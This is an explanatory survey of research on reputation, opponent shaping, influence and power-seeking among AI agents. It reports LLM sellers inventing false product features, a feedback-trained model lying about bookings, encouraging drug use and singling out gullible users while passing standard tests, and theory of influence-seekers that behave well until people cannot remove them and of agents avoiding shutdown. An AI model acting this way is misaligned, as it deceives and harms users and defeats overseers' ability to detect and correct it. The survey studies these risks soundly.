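*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) found a much weaker effect of reputation. It compared ways of getting self-interested language models to cooperate in four games: the prisoner's dilemma, a trust game, a public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, in which each of two players gains by undercutting the other's claim. The six models included Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, and every prompt told the model to maximise its own points.

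Under repetition, a model kept the same partners. Under reputation, it met new partners each round and saw what they had done recently. A fuller record also showed how those partners' past partners had behaved. Under mediation, players could let a third party choose for them, and under contracts they could agree on payments that depended on their actions. On the scale below, 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 if everyone cooperates.

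| Mechanism | Average payoff | After better-scoring models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, partners' own actions | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | – |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The last column comes from a simulation in which models that scored well became more common. Tewolde and colleagues could not run it for reputation because the partners kept changing.

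The fuller record lowered payoffs, perhaps because the models handled the extra history badly. In theory it should have helped, since it can show whether a refusal was justified or selfish. Reputation also worked better when the game was less likely to continue, although concern for future standing should have the opposite effect.

The models punished defection but hardly rewarded cooperation. They defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round, yet they cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history. Partners without a history appear only in the first round, so a general decline in cooperation over time could account for some of this difference. But the models' written reasoning also suggests that they did little to reward cooperation. They sometimes gave reciprocity as a reason under repetition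 but never under reputation, where they mentioned uncertainty about the other players in 58 per cent of decisions.

The reason gossip did so much better than these records is unclear. The chance of another round was 0.8, and cooperation in CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma needs only about 0.5, so a low chance of future rounds doesn't explain the difference. The content may matter, since the gossip messages included judgements while the CoopEval records listed only actions and outcomes. Each population in Zhu and colleagues' main comparison also ran on a single model, which makes it easier for agents to guess how others will read a record. Nobody has yet varied these features one at a time.

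### Experts who can be recognised

Erlei and Meub (2026) built a market from copies of GPT-5.1 in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* and found that reputation had mixed effects. Four experts competed for four customers over 16 rounds. Each customer had a big or a small problem, and only the expert could tell which. A cheap treatment solved small problems and an expensive one solved both kinds, so an expert could profit by giving the cheap treatment and charging for the expensive one. In the reputation condition, customers could recognise an expert from one round to the next but couldn't communicate with each other.

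Experts with no stated objective gave the cheap treatment for almost every big problem when they were anonymous, and for 87 per cent of big problems when customers could recognise them. The customers' total income rose from $103 to $184. Experts instructed to maximise their own payoff never treated a big problem properly in either condition. Their customers' income fell from $160 to $55 when the experts were recognisable, which is less than the $102 the customers would have earned by staying out of the market.

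Much of the problem was that customers chose mainly by price and kept going back to experts who had cheated them, so honesty won an expert little business. Knowing which round is the last also weakens the incentive to be honest, though people who played the same market with real money did cheat less when others could recognise them. Changing the experts' instructions had a far larger effect than reputation. Experts told to care only about fairness left at most 5 per cent of big problems untreated, whether or not customers could recognise them, but they gave more needless expensive treatments when customers could.

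### Penalties from noisy complaints

Online platforms often can't check whether a seller is honest, so they have to rely on complaints. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated a marketplace in which language models wrote product listings and could invent features to win sales. Even when the models were told to be honest, 63 to 80 per cent of the features they added under competitive pressure were false.

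Some misled buyers never complain, and some satisfied buyers complain by mistake. Yang and colleagues therefore designed a penalty that ignores complaints up to a threshold:

loss of reputation = c × (1 + 3.6r) × (complaint rate − 0.075), or zero if the complaint rate is below 0.075

Here c sets the overall strength of the penalty and r is the seller's current reputation, from 0 to 1. A seller with a perfect reputation loses 4.6 times as much as one with a reputation of 0 for the same complaints, because buyers check trusted sellers less carefully and each complaint against one probably means the seller told more lies. Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 91 per cent under a strong flat penalty and 89 per cent under the same rule without the threshold.

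Dishonest sellers lost customers because of the penalty, but the penalty alone hardly changed what they wrote. They began to lie less only when a drop in their rating triggered a note with instructions to watch their reputation and sales and to reconsider what might have hurt them. The note didn't mention honesty. When it stayed in the prompt from then on, the share of false claims fell by about 60 percentage points for the two models that had lied most, and by 17 and 34 points for two others. A generic note at the same moments had no effect. When every prompt explained that lies lead to complaints and lost sales, sellers talked about correcting themselves, but about half of the features they added were still false.

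Yang and colleagues conclude that the sellers became honest out of self-interest, because sellers who could lie without losing reputation kept lying. But those sellers never received the note, since their ratings never fell. When the researchers showed the note in every round, sellers became honest even when lying did not hurt their reputation. The note's text may therefore explain much of the honesty, and it supplied the concern for reputation that the penalty alone had not produced.

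### When a record is worth guarding

Nowak and Sigmund's condition assumes that everyone who knows a record acts on it. Suppose instead that others help a player in good standing more often than one in bad standing by some margin g. If standing depends only on a player's last action, protecting it pays when

δgb > c

In the CoopEval prisoner's dilemma, cooperating costs 1 and gives the partner 2, and the chance of another round is 0.8, so a good record is worth having only if g is above 0.625. The models helped recent defectors at most 20 per cent of the time, so they would have had to help recent cooperators at least 63 to 83 per cent of the time, depending on how often they helped defectors. This is unlikely, given how low payoffs were overall. A model that defected in that population may have understood its reputation and concluded that it was worth little. The self-interested experts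 were in a similar position, because their customers chose experts by price.

A large margin is not enough if the agent can't connect it with its own conduct. Yang and colleagues' sellers lost sales when they lied, but most needed a prompt to look for the cause. Seeing its own label may help a reinforcement learner make this connection. The reasoning models in the gossip study needed less help, since they could work out from the description of the game that future donors would hear about a refusal.

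Agents that came to protect their records usually stopped when doing so no longer benefited them. The reasoning models refused to donate once the game had a known end. If the note disappeared after a seller's rating recovered, the seller went back to inventing features, like the firm that rebuilds its customers' trust to exploit it again. GPT-4o mini was an exception in the gossip study. It donated in 36 per cent of rounds even when no one else could find out, so concern for its record can't have been its only reason to give.

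## Influence over what other agents learn and want

A good reputation pays because of how others already respond to it. An agent can also gain by changing how others respond.

Suppose the trader buys watches from a young repairer still learning the business. If the trader offers more for sound watches, the repairer brings them to this stall. The trader has influenced the repairer's action but not the policy behind it, which is still to sell to the highest bidder. If the trader rejects every faulty watch for a month, the repairer learns to test the springs first, and keeps doing so in weeks when nobody checks. Here the trader has influenced the repairer's learning, and so the policy the repairer will follow later. The repairer may also come to take pride in sound work and test the springs even for buyers who would never notice. In that case the trader has influenced the repairer's preferences,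 changing what the repairer is trying to get.

Influencing an action benefits the trader at once, but the trader has to earn that influence again with the next delivery. Influencing what the repairer learns often requires a sacrifice at first, and the benefit continues for as long as the lesson lasts. Influence on preferences can last even longer, because a repairer whose tastes have changed has no mistake to discover, whereas one who has learned a false lesson will drop it on finding out the truth.

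### One step of another agent's learning

*Opponent shaping* means choosing actions for their effect on how another agent learns. The "opponent" can also be a partner. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) introduced it with a method called LOLA, in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*.

Let x be a number that fixes the first agent's policy and y a number that fixes the second's. Their expected payoffs, V₁ and V₂, depend on both. An ordinary learner, which researchers in this field call naive, treats the other agent as a fixed part of its environment. If the second agent is naive, it changes y by

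Δy = η × ∂V₂/∂y

where ∂V₂/∂y is the rate at which its payoff rises with y, and η is its step size. A naive first agent would change x in the same way. A LOLA agent instead evaluates its payoff as it will be after the other agent's next step. For a small step this is

V₁(x, y + Δy) ≈ V₁(x, y) + Δy × ∂V₁/∂y

The size of Δy depends on x, so the first agent can affect it. Differentiating by x gives the slope that LOLA follows:

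∂V₁/∂x + η × ∂V₁/∂y × ∂²V₂/∂x∂y

A naive learner uses only the first term. The added term is the product of how much the first agent gains when y rises and how much a change in x speeds up that rise. If each policy consists of several numbers, the same formula holds with vectors and a matrix.

The prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 gives a small example. The second agent cooperates with probability y in every round. The first cooperates with probability x if its partner cooperated in the previous round, and otherwise defects. Ignoring the opening round, their average payoffs are

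V₁ = 1 + 4y − xy − xy²

V₂ = 1 + 4xy − y − xy²

Let x and y both start at 0.5. The first agent's naive slope is −0.75, because a naive learner takes y as given and each favour it returns lowers its own payoff. The first agent therefore returns fewer favours. Once x falls to about a third, the second agent no longer gains by cooperating either, and both move towards defection.

With η = 0.2, the LOLA slope is −0.75 + 0.2 × 3 × 3 = 1.05, so a LOLA agent returns more favours. Raising x from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers its payoff by 0.075 per round at first. But the second agent's next step rises from 0.10 to 0.16, and the extra 0.06 of cooperation is worth about 0.18 to the first agent. These figures give a net gain of 0.105. An exact calculation gives 0.063, partly because LOLA doesn't account for a partner's cooperation being worth less to an agent that returns more of it. If the partner's learning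 rate η were below 1/12, the added term would be too small to outweigh the −0.75, and the LOLA agent would also return fewer favours.

Foerster and colleagues used a dilemma in which each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other player gets −3. Over 50 runs, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98, close to the score for permanent defection, while pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 and played in line with tit-for-tat 81 per cent of the time.

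LOLA's weakness is that the agent needs to know the other agent's payoffs, policy and learning rule. In a game where two agents collect coloured coins and hurt each other by taking the other's colour, LOLA agents with access to each other's policies took their own colour about 80 per cent of the time. This fell to about 60 per cent when they had to estimate those policies from play. Collecting coins regardless of colour would give 50 per cent.

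LOLA also goes wrong when both agents are shaping each other, because each treats the other as naive. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant". It can lead to very low payoffs in the game of chicken, where two drivers head for each other and each hopes the other will swerve. When a crash gave each driver a payoff of −100, two LOLA agents averaged about −86, because each kept going straight to teach the other to swerve.

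### Shaping without a model of the learner

That chicken result comes from Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), who proposed an alternative in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, or M-FOS. They treat the other agent's whole course of learning as a larger game. Each move in this game is the choice of a policy for an entire episode, after which the other agent updates its own policy. The shaper's payoff is its total over 100 such episodes, and ordinary trial-and-error methods search for the sequence of policies that earns the most. The shaper doesn't need a formula for the other agent's learning rule because it can observe the results. In the simplest games it could still see the other agent's current policy, but in the coin game it saw only past play.

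In their tournament, which used the same dilemma as the LOLA experiments, a naive learner's fate depended a good deal on whom it met:

| The naive learner's partner | Partner's average payoff | Naive learner's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Another naive learner** | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| **LOLA** | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| **M-FOS** | −0.51 | −2.14 |

LOLA took the larger share of the gains, but the naive learner also did better than it would have with another naive learner. M-FOS left it worse off, and even below the −2 it could have guaranteed itself by always defecting. The M-FOS agent played tit-for-tat until the learner was cooperating, then switched back and forth between defection and a policy that made cooperation worthwhile again. The naive learner changed its policy in small steps and was always adapting to a policy the M-FOS agent had already dropped.

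A shaper can exploit weaknesses other than slow learning. Lu and colleagues also tested M-FOS against an agent that saw its next policy in advance and played the best response to it. M-FOS still averaged −0.71, using a strategy close to one that Press and Dyson discovered in 2012 and called extortion. An extortioner responds so that its partner always earns more by cooperating more, but most of the gain goes to the extortioner. A partner that only maximises its own payoff against the current policy will cooperate despite the unequal split.

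Two M-FOS agents averaged −1.01 against each other, mostly by playing tit-for-tat. To get this result, Lu and colleagues first trained the agent with naive learners, then gradually replaced these with other M-FOS agents. The results against LOLA are less clear because they varied with the method used to train M-FOS. With a genetic algorithm, M-FOS exploited LOLA heavily, scoring −0.73 to LOLA's −2.09. With PPO, the standard reinforcement-learning method, the two scored almost the same, at −1.03 and −1.02.

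*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes Advantage Alignment, a more recent version that fits shaping into a single formula and also works with many agents and complicated environments. An action's advantage is how much better it does than the policy's average. The agent multiplies the other agent's advantage by a running total of how well things have recently gone for itself, then adds the result to its own advantage. It therefore favours actions that help the other agent when things have gone well, and actions that hurt the other agent when they have gone badly. This reciprocity comes from a calculation about influence, as the reward has no term for fairness or revenge.

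### ShapeLLM

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) brought shaping to language models in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*. Their method, ShapeLLM, pairs two copies of Google's gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model. Each copy reads a description of the game and the previous round's result, and replies with a single token, such as C or D. An episode lasts 20 rounds.

PPO updates the naive copy after every episode to increase its payoff in that episode. It updates the shaper after five episodes to increase the shaper's total payoff over all five. The shaper's prompt also contains a running tally of past outcomes that carries over between episodes, so it can track changes in its partner's behaviour. After training, each pair played 100 test games.

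In the prisoner's dilemma used here, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. In matching pennies, one player wins 1 from the other if their choices match and loses 1 if they don't. In chicken, each player gets 2 if both swerve and −5 if they crash. If only one swerves, that player gets 1 and the other gets 3. In the stag hunt, each player gets 4 if both hunt the stag and 1 if both hunt hares. If they choose differently, the hare hunter gets 3 and the stag hunter gets 0. The last game is the prisoner's dilemma with the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation raised to 6.

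| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Shaper's partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| **Matching pennies** | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| **Chicken** | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| **Stag hunt** | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| **Dilemma with a bonus for the shaper** | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

The shaping figures are averages over five random seeds. In chicken, each run with two naive learners settled on one player going straight and the other swerving, so the average payoff of 2 is the mean of 3 and 1. In runs with a shaper, the shaper always got the better position.

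In the ordinary dilemma, the shaper ended up defecting almost all the time while its partner went on cooperating. Early in training, the shaper sharply reduced its own cooperation, then held it steady for a while, which kept the partner cooperating, and finally let it decline. Partners that started less cooperative got a longer period of cooperation before the shaper exploited them, and their final payoffs were very slightly higher. Those that began by cooperating about 75, 50 and 25 per cent of the time finished with payoffs of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.07, respectively.

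The partner could have earned at least 1 per round by always defecting, but oddly it didn't learn to. One possible reason is that by then it rarely defected, so it got little evidence of what defecting would earn.

The shaper's reward includes no term for influence. In the ordinary dilemma, it receives the same payoffs as a naive learner. But its training adds them up over a period in which its partner learns, so giving up reward in one episode can increase its reward in the next. An agent trained on single episodes gets no credit for what its partner learns afterwards. Likewise, the trader whose episodes ended after each sale had no reason to care about reputation.

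It is less certain that the longer horizon is enough by itself. To test whether the shaper's extra information explained its success, Garcia Segura and colleagues gave one naive learner a tally of the current episode. In the dilemma, both players still ended at 1.00. In chicken, the better-informed player scored 2.60 against 1.38, but only because of how the models happened to start out. When the researchers changed the letters that stood for the partner's moves, the better-informed player always got the worse position. However, this tally was wiped after each episode, while the shaper's was not. The shaper had both a longer horizon and a longer memory, and no experiment separated the two. The researchers also adjusted the shaper's training settings for each game. In the main dilemma experiment, the shaper's learning rate was a tenth of its partner's, which made it somewhat like a player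 who can commit to a Stackelberg action while others adapt to it.

The study used one small model, and the agents couldn't talk. Larger models might be harder to shape, or better at shaping.

### Partners that adapt within an episode

The horizon doesn't have to cover several rounds of training if the partner adapts faster than that. Language models can adapt to their input without any change to their parameters, which is known as in-context learning. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), at Google, studied its effect on small sequence models in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. Their agents played dilemmas of 100 rounds, half the time with another learner and half the time with a simple fixed strategy drawn at random. An agent wasn't told which it had met, so it had to work out its partner's strategy from the partner's moves.

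The researchers then studied the steps of this process separately. An agent trained only against the fixed strategies learned to identify each one and play the best response to it within the episode. When they froze this agent and trained a new one against it, the new agent learned to extort it. When two extortioners trained against each other, each pushed the other to cooperate more, and both did.

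Agents in the mixed population, where all of this happened at once, ended up cooperating. They ended up defecting if they met only other learners, or if they knew from the start whom they were facing. The second result is rather surprising, but Weis and colleagues explain that an agent that already knows its partner doesn't need to adapt during play, so others can't shape how it adapts. The population included no long-horizon shaper, and the agents used standard reinforcement learning. Language-model agents also learn in context and meet many kinds of partner, so the same pressures might arise among them, but this experiment didn't test that.

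### Influence as part of the reward

Other researchers have put influence into the reward on purpose. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, paid agents a weighted sum of their reward from the game and a bonus for affecting what others did. The bonus compares the other agent's action probabilities, given what the first agent actually did, with the average of those probabilities over everything it might have done:

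influence = Σ p(action | what the agent did) × ln [p(action | what the agent did) / p(action)]

Suppose an agent is equally likely to move or stand still, and its partner turns left with probability 0.9 if the agent moves and 0.1 if the agent stands still. Overall, the partner turns left half the time. If the agent moves, its influence is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, or about 0.37. It would be 0 if the partner's choice didn't depend on the agent's. The influence bonus is the same whether turning left helps the partner or hurts it.

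The agents played two games in which they gathered apples, and a group did best if its members showed restraint or shared the work. Groups with the bonus earned more in both games. In one run, an agent with the bonus moved only when going after an apple. Its movements therefore signalled to a neighbour that there was an apple outside the neighbour's view, which gave the agent influence over the neighbour.

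When the agents could also send messages, those who were influenced most often tended to earn more from the game, with a correlation of 0.67 in one game and 0.34 in the other. Jaques and colleagues take this as evidence that the messages carried useful information, because listeners were free to ignore them and got no bonus for listening. But the correlation comes from 100 training conditions with different settings, so some of it may arise only because agents in better-trained groups both listen more and earn more. Jaques and colleagues add that agents who meet repeatedly lose influence if they lie, which might not hold for strangers, and that influence through actions could also be uncooperative.

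In *Wanting to be Understood*, Fernando, Banarse and Osindero (2025) rewarded agents for influencing and for being influenced. Two agents moved around a circle and felt a signal when they touched each other or a fixed object. Each agent got the first reward when its actions helped to predict what it felt next, and the second when what it felt helped to predict its next actions. The agents came to spend most of their time with each other, even without the reward for being influenced.

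In a harder task, one agent earned points when the other was in a particular half of the circle, and only the first agent knew which half. Without the social rewards, the second agent had no reason to go there. With them, the first agent learned to lead it to the correct half by interacting with it, though this worked less well when the researchers removed the reward for being influenced. The researchers gave both agents rewards for interacting, but the first agent learned by itself to use those rewards to steer its partner.

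Influence is a stated objective in these experiments, so an agent would keep seeking it even where it brought no other benefit. ShapeLLM's shaper has no such objective, so if its partner stopped learning, further training should remove any behaviour that served only to teach the partner.

### Recommenders and users' tastes

People also learn and change their tastes, so a recommender can gain by making its users easier to predict. In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, users with certain tastes chose more predictably than others, and users drifted towards tastes that were convenient given what they expected to see.

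The researchers scored each recommender's choices in three ways: by the tastes users had at the time, by the tastes they had started with, and by the tastes they would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

| Recommender | By current tastes | By original tastes | By tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trained for the next click** | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| **Trained for long-term engagement** | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
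| **Long-term, scored on all three** | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Users of the long-term recommender were the most engaged, but with their original preferences they would have found the same items worthless. Adding the other two scores to the training objective prevented most of this, but it also reduced engagement by about 30 per cent, which a company might not accept.

A company can't observe its users' tastes directly, so Carroll and colleagues trained a second model to predict them from logs of what users had seen and clicked. The model ranked the recommenders correctly but overestimated the manipulative one's combined score, at 8.91 when the true figure was 6.33. The researchers also chose a setting in which manipulation would be rewarded, so their results show how the incentive works but not how strongly real recommenders act on it.

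### Language models and the thumbs-up

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on approval from simulated users. Their main model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had already been through safety training. In each training cycle, it talked to users played by other language models, received a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and was updated. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few cycles.

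The model learned different behavior in different settings. When a booking tool failed, it told users the booking had gone through. When users asked about politics, it agreed with even their most extreme views. In a therapy setting, it encouraged users who wanted to go back to drugs to do so. When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, it left out the risks, because the simulated users who went ahead had a good experience and gave better ratings afterwards.

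Only the case of the undecided users, which Williams and colleagues admit was unrealistic, clearly required the model to change what users did to get a better rating. Users in the therapy setting already wanted encouragement, and the model learned to supply it.

Their most worrying result came from another version of the therapy setting, in which only 2 per cent of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their background and behaved well with everyone else. It could do this even when the background didn't say they were gullible. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original.

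Adding ordinary safety training data did little to fix the problem, even when it made up 75 per cent of the training data, though it improved scores on the standard tests. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations helped more. In the booking setting, however, the model trained on the filtered conversations stopped lying about bookings but began to talk users out of travelling, for example by mentioning the weather.

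When the researchers asked the model to reason before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. An observer who relied on that reasoning would have concluded that the model cared about users' welfare, though its replies tracked their approval.

The manipulation emerged in conversations of one or two turns, where the rating arrived almost at once, so it didn't require a long horizon. Training over as many as ten steps didn't clearly make it worse, which the researchers attribute to unstable training. They expect better long-horizon methods to make manipulation more effective.

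The users were all simulated, but Williams and colleagues point to a concurrent study by Wen and others in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real people about whether the models' answers were correct. This is a milder form of the same problem.

### Who gains

One way to judge influence is to compare the other agent's payoff with what it would have received without the influence. By that measure, ShapeLLM's shaper helped its partner in the stag hunt, where the same outcome was best for both. It harmed its partner in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, but helped it when the payoffs were changed so that the shaper earned more from mutual cooperation than from exploitation. The shaper used the same method of influence in all three games, which differed only in their payoffs.

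Payoffs alone don't determine how an agent influences a learner, since LOLA and M-FOS had opposite effects on a naive learner in the same dilemma. LOLA looked one step ahead, and the best way to get cooperation over one step was to reward it. M-FOS could plan for 100 episodes, long enough to build up cooperation, exploit it and build it up again. A longer horizon gives an agent a reason to protect its reputation with partners who remember and draw conclusions, but it also gives the agent time to cheat repeatedly when a partner adapts only to the latest episode.

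The outcome is usually better when both agents can shape each other's learning. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) notes that M-FOS commonly exploits naive learners but learns reciprocity when it trains against itself. However, the LOLA agents in the game of chicken show that two shapers can both end up far worse off when neither yields to the other's influence.

Being free to ignore the influence also offers some protection, as it did for the listeners in the apple games, but only if people respond to what is good for them. A user who gives a thumbs-up to a false booking confirmation is free not to, but doesn't know that there is no ticket.

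The comparison becomes harder when influence changes preferences. In that simulation, users of the long-term recommender did best when judged by their current tastes and worst when judged by their original ones. Carroll and colleagues respond by counting several sets of tastes at once, which is cautious but also penalises changes that a user would welcome. The repairer who learned to take pride in sound work may be glad of the trader's influence, but a user who became easier to please because of a recommender may be just as glad of that change.

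## Power as a goal useful for many ends

An agent that shapes a partner's learning does so because the payoffs of a particular game reward it, but influence might be useful for almost any goal. A trader who wants to get rich benefits from suppliers who listen, and so does one who wants to give reliable watches to the poor. If most final goals give an agent a reason to seek influence, an observer who doesn't know the agent's goal could still predict that it will seek influence.

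Researchers call this idea instrumental convergence. Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom wrote the best-known early versions of the argument, which has four steps:

1. The agent has a final goal and chooses actions that it expects to serve that goal.
2. Some things, such as staying in operation, resources, information and influence, raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals and in a wide range of situations.
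3. An agent that understands its situation well enough will pursue these things as means.
4. Agents with very different final goals will therefore tend to pursue the same means.

The first step is an assumption about the agent, and it fails for agents like the Q-learner that cooperated with its own past while storing only two averages. The second is hard to deny, since an agent that no longer exists can't do much to achieve any goal. Most of the dispute is about the third, because an agent may have other goals that conflict with the means. Writers usually group these means under the word "power", the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. Money and influence over other agents are both sources of power.

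Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) uses instrumental convergence in a larger argument with six premises: (1) by 2070, it will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents; (2) there will be strong incentives to build them; (3) building agents with the right aims will be much harder than building ones that only look attractive to use; (4) some agents with the wrong aims will seek power over people; (5) this problem will grow until humanity has no power left; and (6) that would be an existential catastrophe. Instrumental convergence mainly supports the fourth premise.

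### Influence-seekers that pass the test

Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, starts from training rather than an agent's reasoning. Training tries a vast number of policies and keeps those that score well. Suppose one policy does its work because it has the goal its designers intended, while another does the same work because good results lead people to give it more influence. If the second policy reflects a good enough understanding of the world, both score well, and the scores don't favour the first.

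Christiano did not know how often training would produce the second kind. One reason to worry is that many goals lead to influence-seeking, while the intended goal is a narrow target. One reason for reassurance is that training changes successful policies gradually, so a policy might have roughly the right goal before it is sophisticated enough for influence-seeking to improve its score. However, if its grasp of the goal is still imperfect at that point, a little more influence-seeking may raise its score as much as a better grasp would. Christiano thought it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default. He thought it possible, but less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

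Testing may not remove a policy of seeking influence once a system has learned it. If developers give more responsibility to systems that seem honest, seeming honest becomes the best way to gain influence. A system with this policy behaves well while it needs people's trust and stops when they can no longer take its influence away. Its good behavior is much like that of an ordinary firm imitating one that always works hard.

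However, equal scores only explain why training might fail to remove influence-seekers, not why it would produce them. Christiano's explanation for the latter is that many more goals lead to influence-seeking than match the designers' intentions.

### Averaging over every possible goal

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, found a way to do this kind of counting exactly. They keep the agent's environment fixed and draw its reward function at random. Their measure, POWER, takes capital letters to distinguish it from the everyday word:

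POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over reward functions of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the return from state s under the best possible policy for a given reward function. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can't change. The factor (1 − γ)/γ converts the rest into an average reward per step.

Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. An agent that is switched off for good stays in one state, so its POWER is the average of a single draw, 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states and remain in either will pick the better one, so its POWER is the average of the larger of two draws, 2/3. With three states, POWER is 3/4, and with n states it is n/(n + 1). Each extra state adds less than the one before, and going from nine to ten adds only 0.009.

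Turner and colleagues proved that keeping options open tends to be optimal for "most" reward functions, provided the larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller one. To see what "most" means, suppose an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward can end up switched off or in one of two other lasting states, and that the three rewards are 3, 2 and 1. In four of the six ways to assign these rewards, the 3 goes to a state the agent can reach only by staying on, so avoiding shutdown is optimal. With 1,000 lasting states and a single highest reward, avoiding shutdown would be optimal in 999 of every 1,000 assignments.

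The theorems cover optimal policies in finite, fully observable environments. Even there, seeking POWER is not always optimal, and Turner and colleagues give an example in which it is a detour for most reward functions. They conjecture that far-sighted agents will tend to gather resources at other agents' expense, but add that nobody yet understands formally when seeking POWER takes power away from others.

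### Two agents on a small grid

Harris and Suo (2022) explored that question in *Instrumental convergence* with two simulated agents, which they call the human and the AI. For each pair of reward functions, the human first learns its best policy while the AI moves at random. The researchers then freeze the human's policy, and the AI learns its best response. An agent's POWER in a position is the value it can expect from there with these policies, averaged over many pairs of reward functions.

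This procedure assumes that an AI learns so much faster than people that their policies seem fixed by comparison. The human's moves can depend on where the AI is, but the human never revises its policy after meeting an AI that has learned to exploit it. The relationship is much more one-sided than when two agents shape each other's learning.

The smallest world is a three-by-three grid, where an agent in the middle has more possible moves than one in a corner. The agents can share a cell and can't block each other. Each of the 81 combinations of positions has its own reward for each agent.

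When the two reward functions are identical, both agents always receive the same reward, so every combination of positions is worth the same to both, and the correlation between their POWERs is 1. The human is slightly better off in a corner with the AI in the middle (0.921) than in the middle with the AI in a corner (0.914), because the AI makes better use of the middle position for both.

When the human's and the AI's reward functions are unrelated, the human has the most POWER in the middle with the AI in a corner. The human loses POWER when the AI has more options, but the AI's POWER hardly depends on where the human is. Across all 81 combinations of positions, the correlation between their POWERs is about −0.5, although the correlation between their rewards is 0.

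The two agents can conflict, even though their goals are unrelated and they can't bump into each other, because the human's reward depends partly on where the AI is. An AI with more options can more easily reach a combination of positions that suits it, whatever the effect on the human. If each agent's reward depended only on its own position, nothing the AI did on this grid could affect the human. So the result applies to agents that care about the same features of the world, even if they have different preferences about them.

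Harris and Suo also mixed the two cases by giving the agents identical rewards with some probability and unrelated rewards otherwise. The correlation between the agents' POWERs rose to zero when the correlation between their rewards was about 0.2, though this figure depends on the method of mixing. A positive correlation would not rule out particular conflicts, since even two friends who enjoy building together in Minecraft can't both mine the same block of gold.

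A larger maze with 31 cells gave similar results, with a correlation of −0.54 for short-sighted agents (γ = 0.1) and −0.32 for far-sighted ones (γ = 0.99). When Harris and Suo barred the agents from sharing a cell, so that each could block the other, both correlations became −0.45. The short-sighted agents were less at odds than before because both did better by avoiding each other. The far-sighted agents were more at odds because the AI gained from positions where it could trap the human in a dead end. Signs of this option appeared rather abruptly once γ rose above about 0.9.

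### When one agent's gain is another's loss

Jacob Stavrianos, working with Turner, proved that in games where the players' payoffs always add up to the same total, the players' combined power is at least that total, and equals it exactly when they are in equilibrium. A player's power here is the payoff it could expect from its best response to what the others are doing, averaged over the goals it might have.

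In matching pennies, if both players choose heads half the time, neither can expect more than 0 whatever it does, so their total power is 0. If both choose heads 70 per cent of the time, the player who wins on a match could expect 0.4 by always choosing heads, and the other could expect 0.4 by always choosing tails, so their total power is 0.8. Each can exploit the other's mistake, just as either of two beginners at chess could win easily by playing well. As the players improve, these opportunities disappear, until one can gain power only if another loses it.

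In most dealings between a trader and customers, the total amount of power is not fixed. By the same measure, two patient players in the repeated prisoner's dilemma have a total power of 6 per round if both follow grim trigger, but only 2 if both always defect, and both outcomes are equilibria. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, imagines a group of friends who would all accept any pizza topping that one of them suggested. Each friend has complete power over the pizza without taking any from the others. Power becomes scarcer when people want different things and refuse to give way.

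### How much the theorems predict

Tarsney thinks there is some truth in instrumental convergence, but that it may not predict much. In his framework, a position is more powerful if it lets the agent bring about a wider range of outcomes, or a wider range of probabilities for those outcomes. If one position offers everything that another does and more, an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely to pick the first. If the first also allows an improvement on each option in the second, as extra money might, any agent that prefers some outcomes to others will pick it, and will even accept a small risk to reach it.

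Real choices usually close off some options while opening up others. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One position lets an agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, with 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that would be content with anything except one bad outcome is certain to be content in the first position, but has a 5/6 chance in the second. An agent that wants one particular outcome has a 1/3 chance of getting it in the first position and a 1/2 chance in the second. Predicting which position an agent is more likely to choose therefore requires knowing something about its goals. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict such choices.

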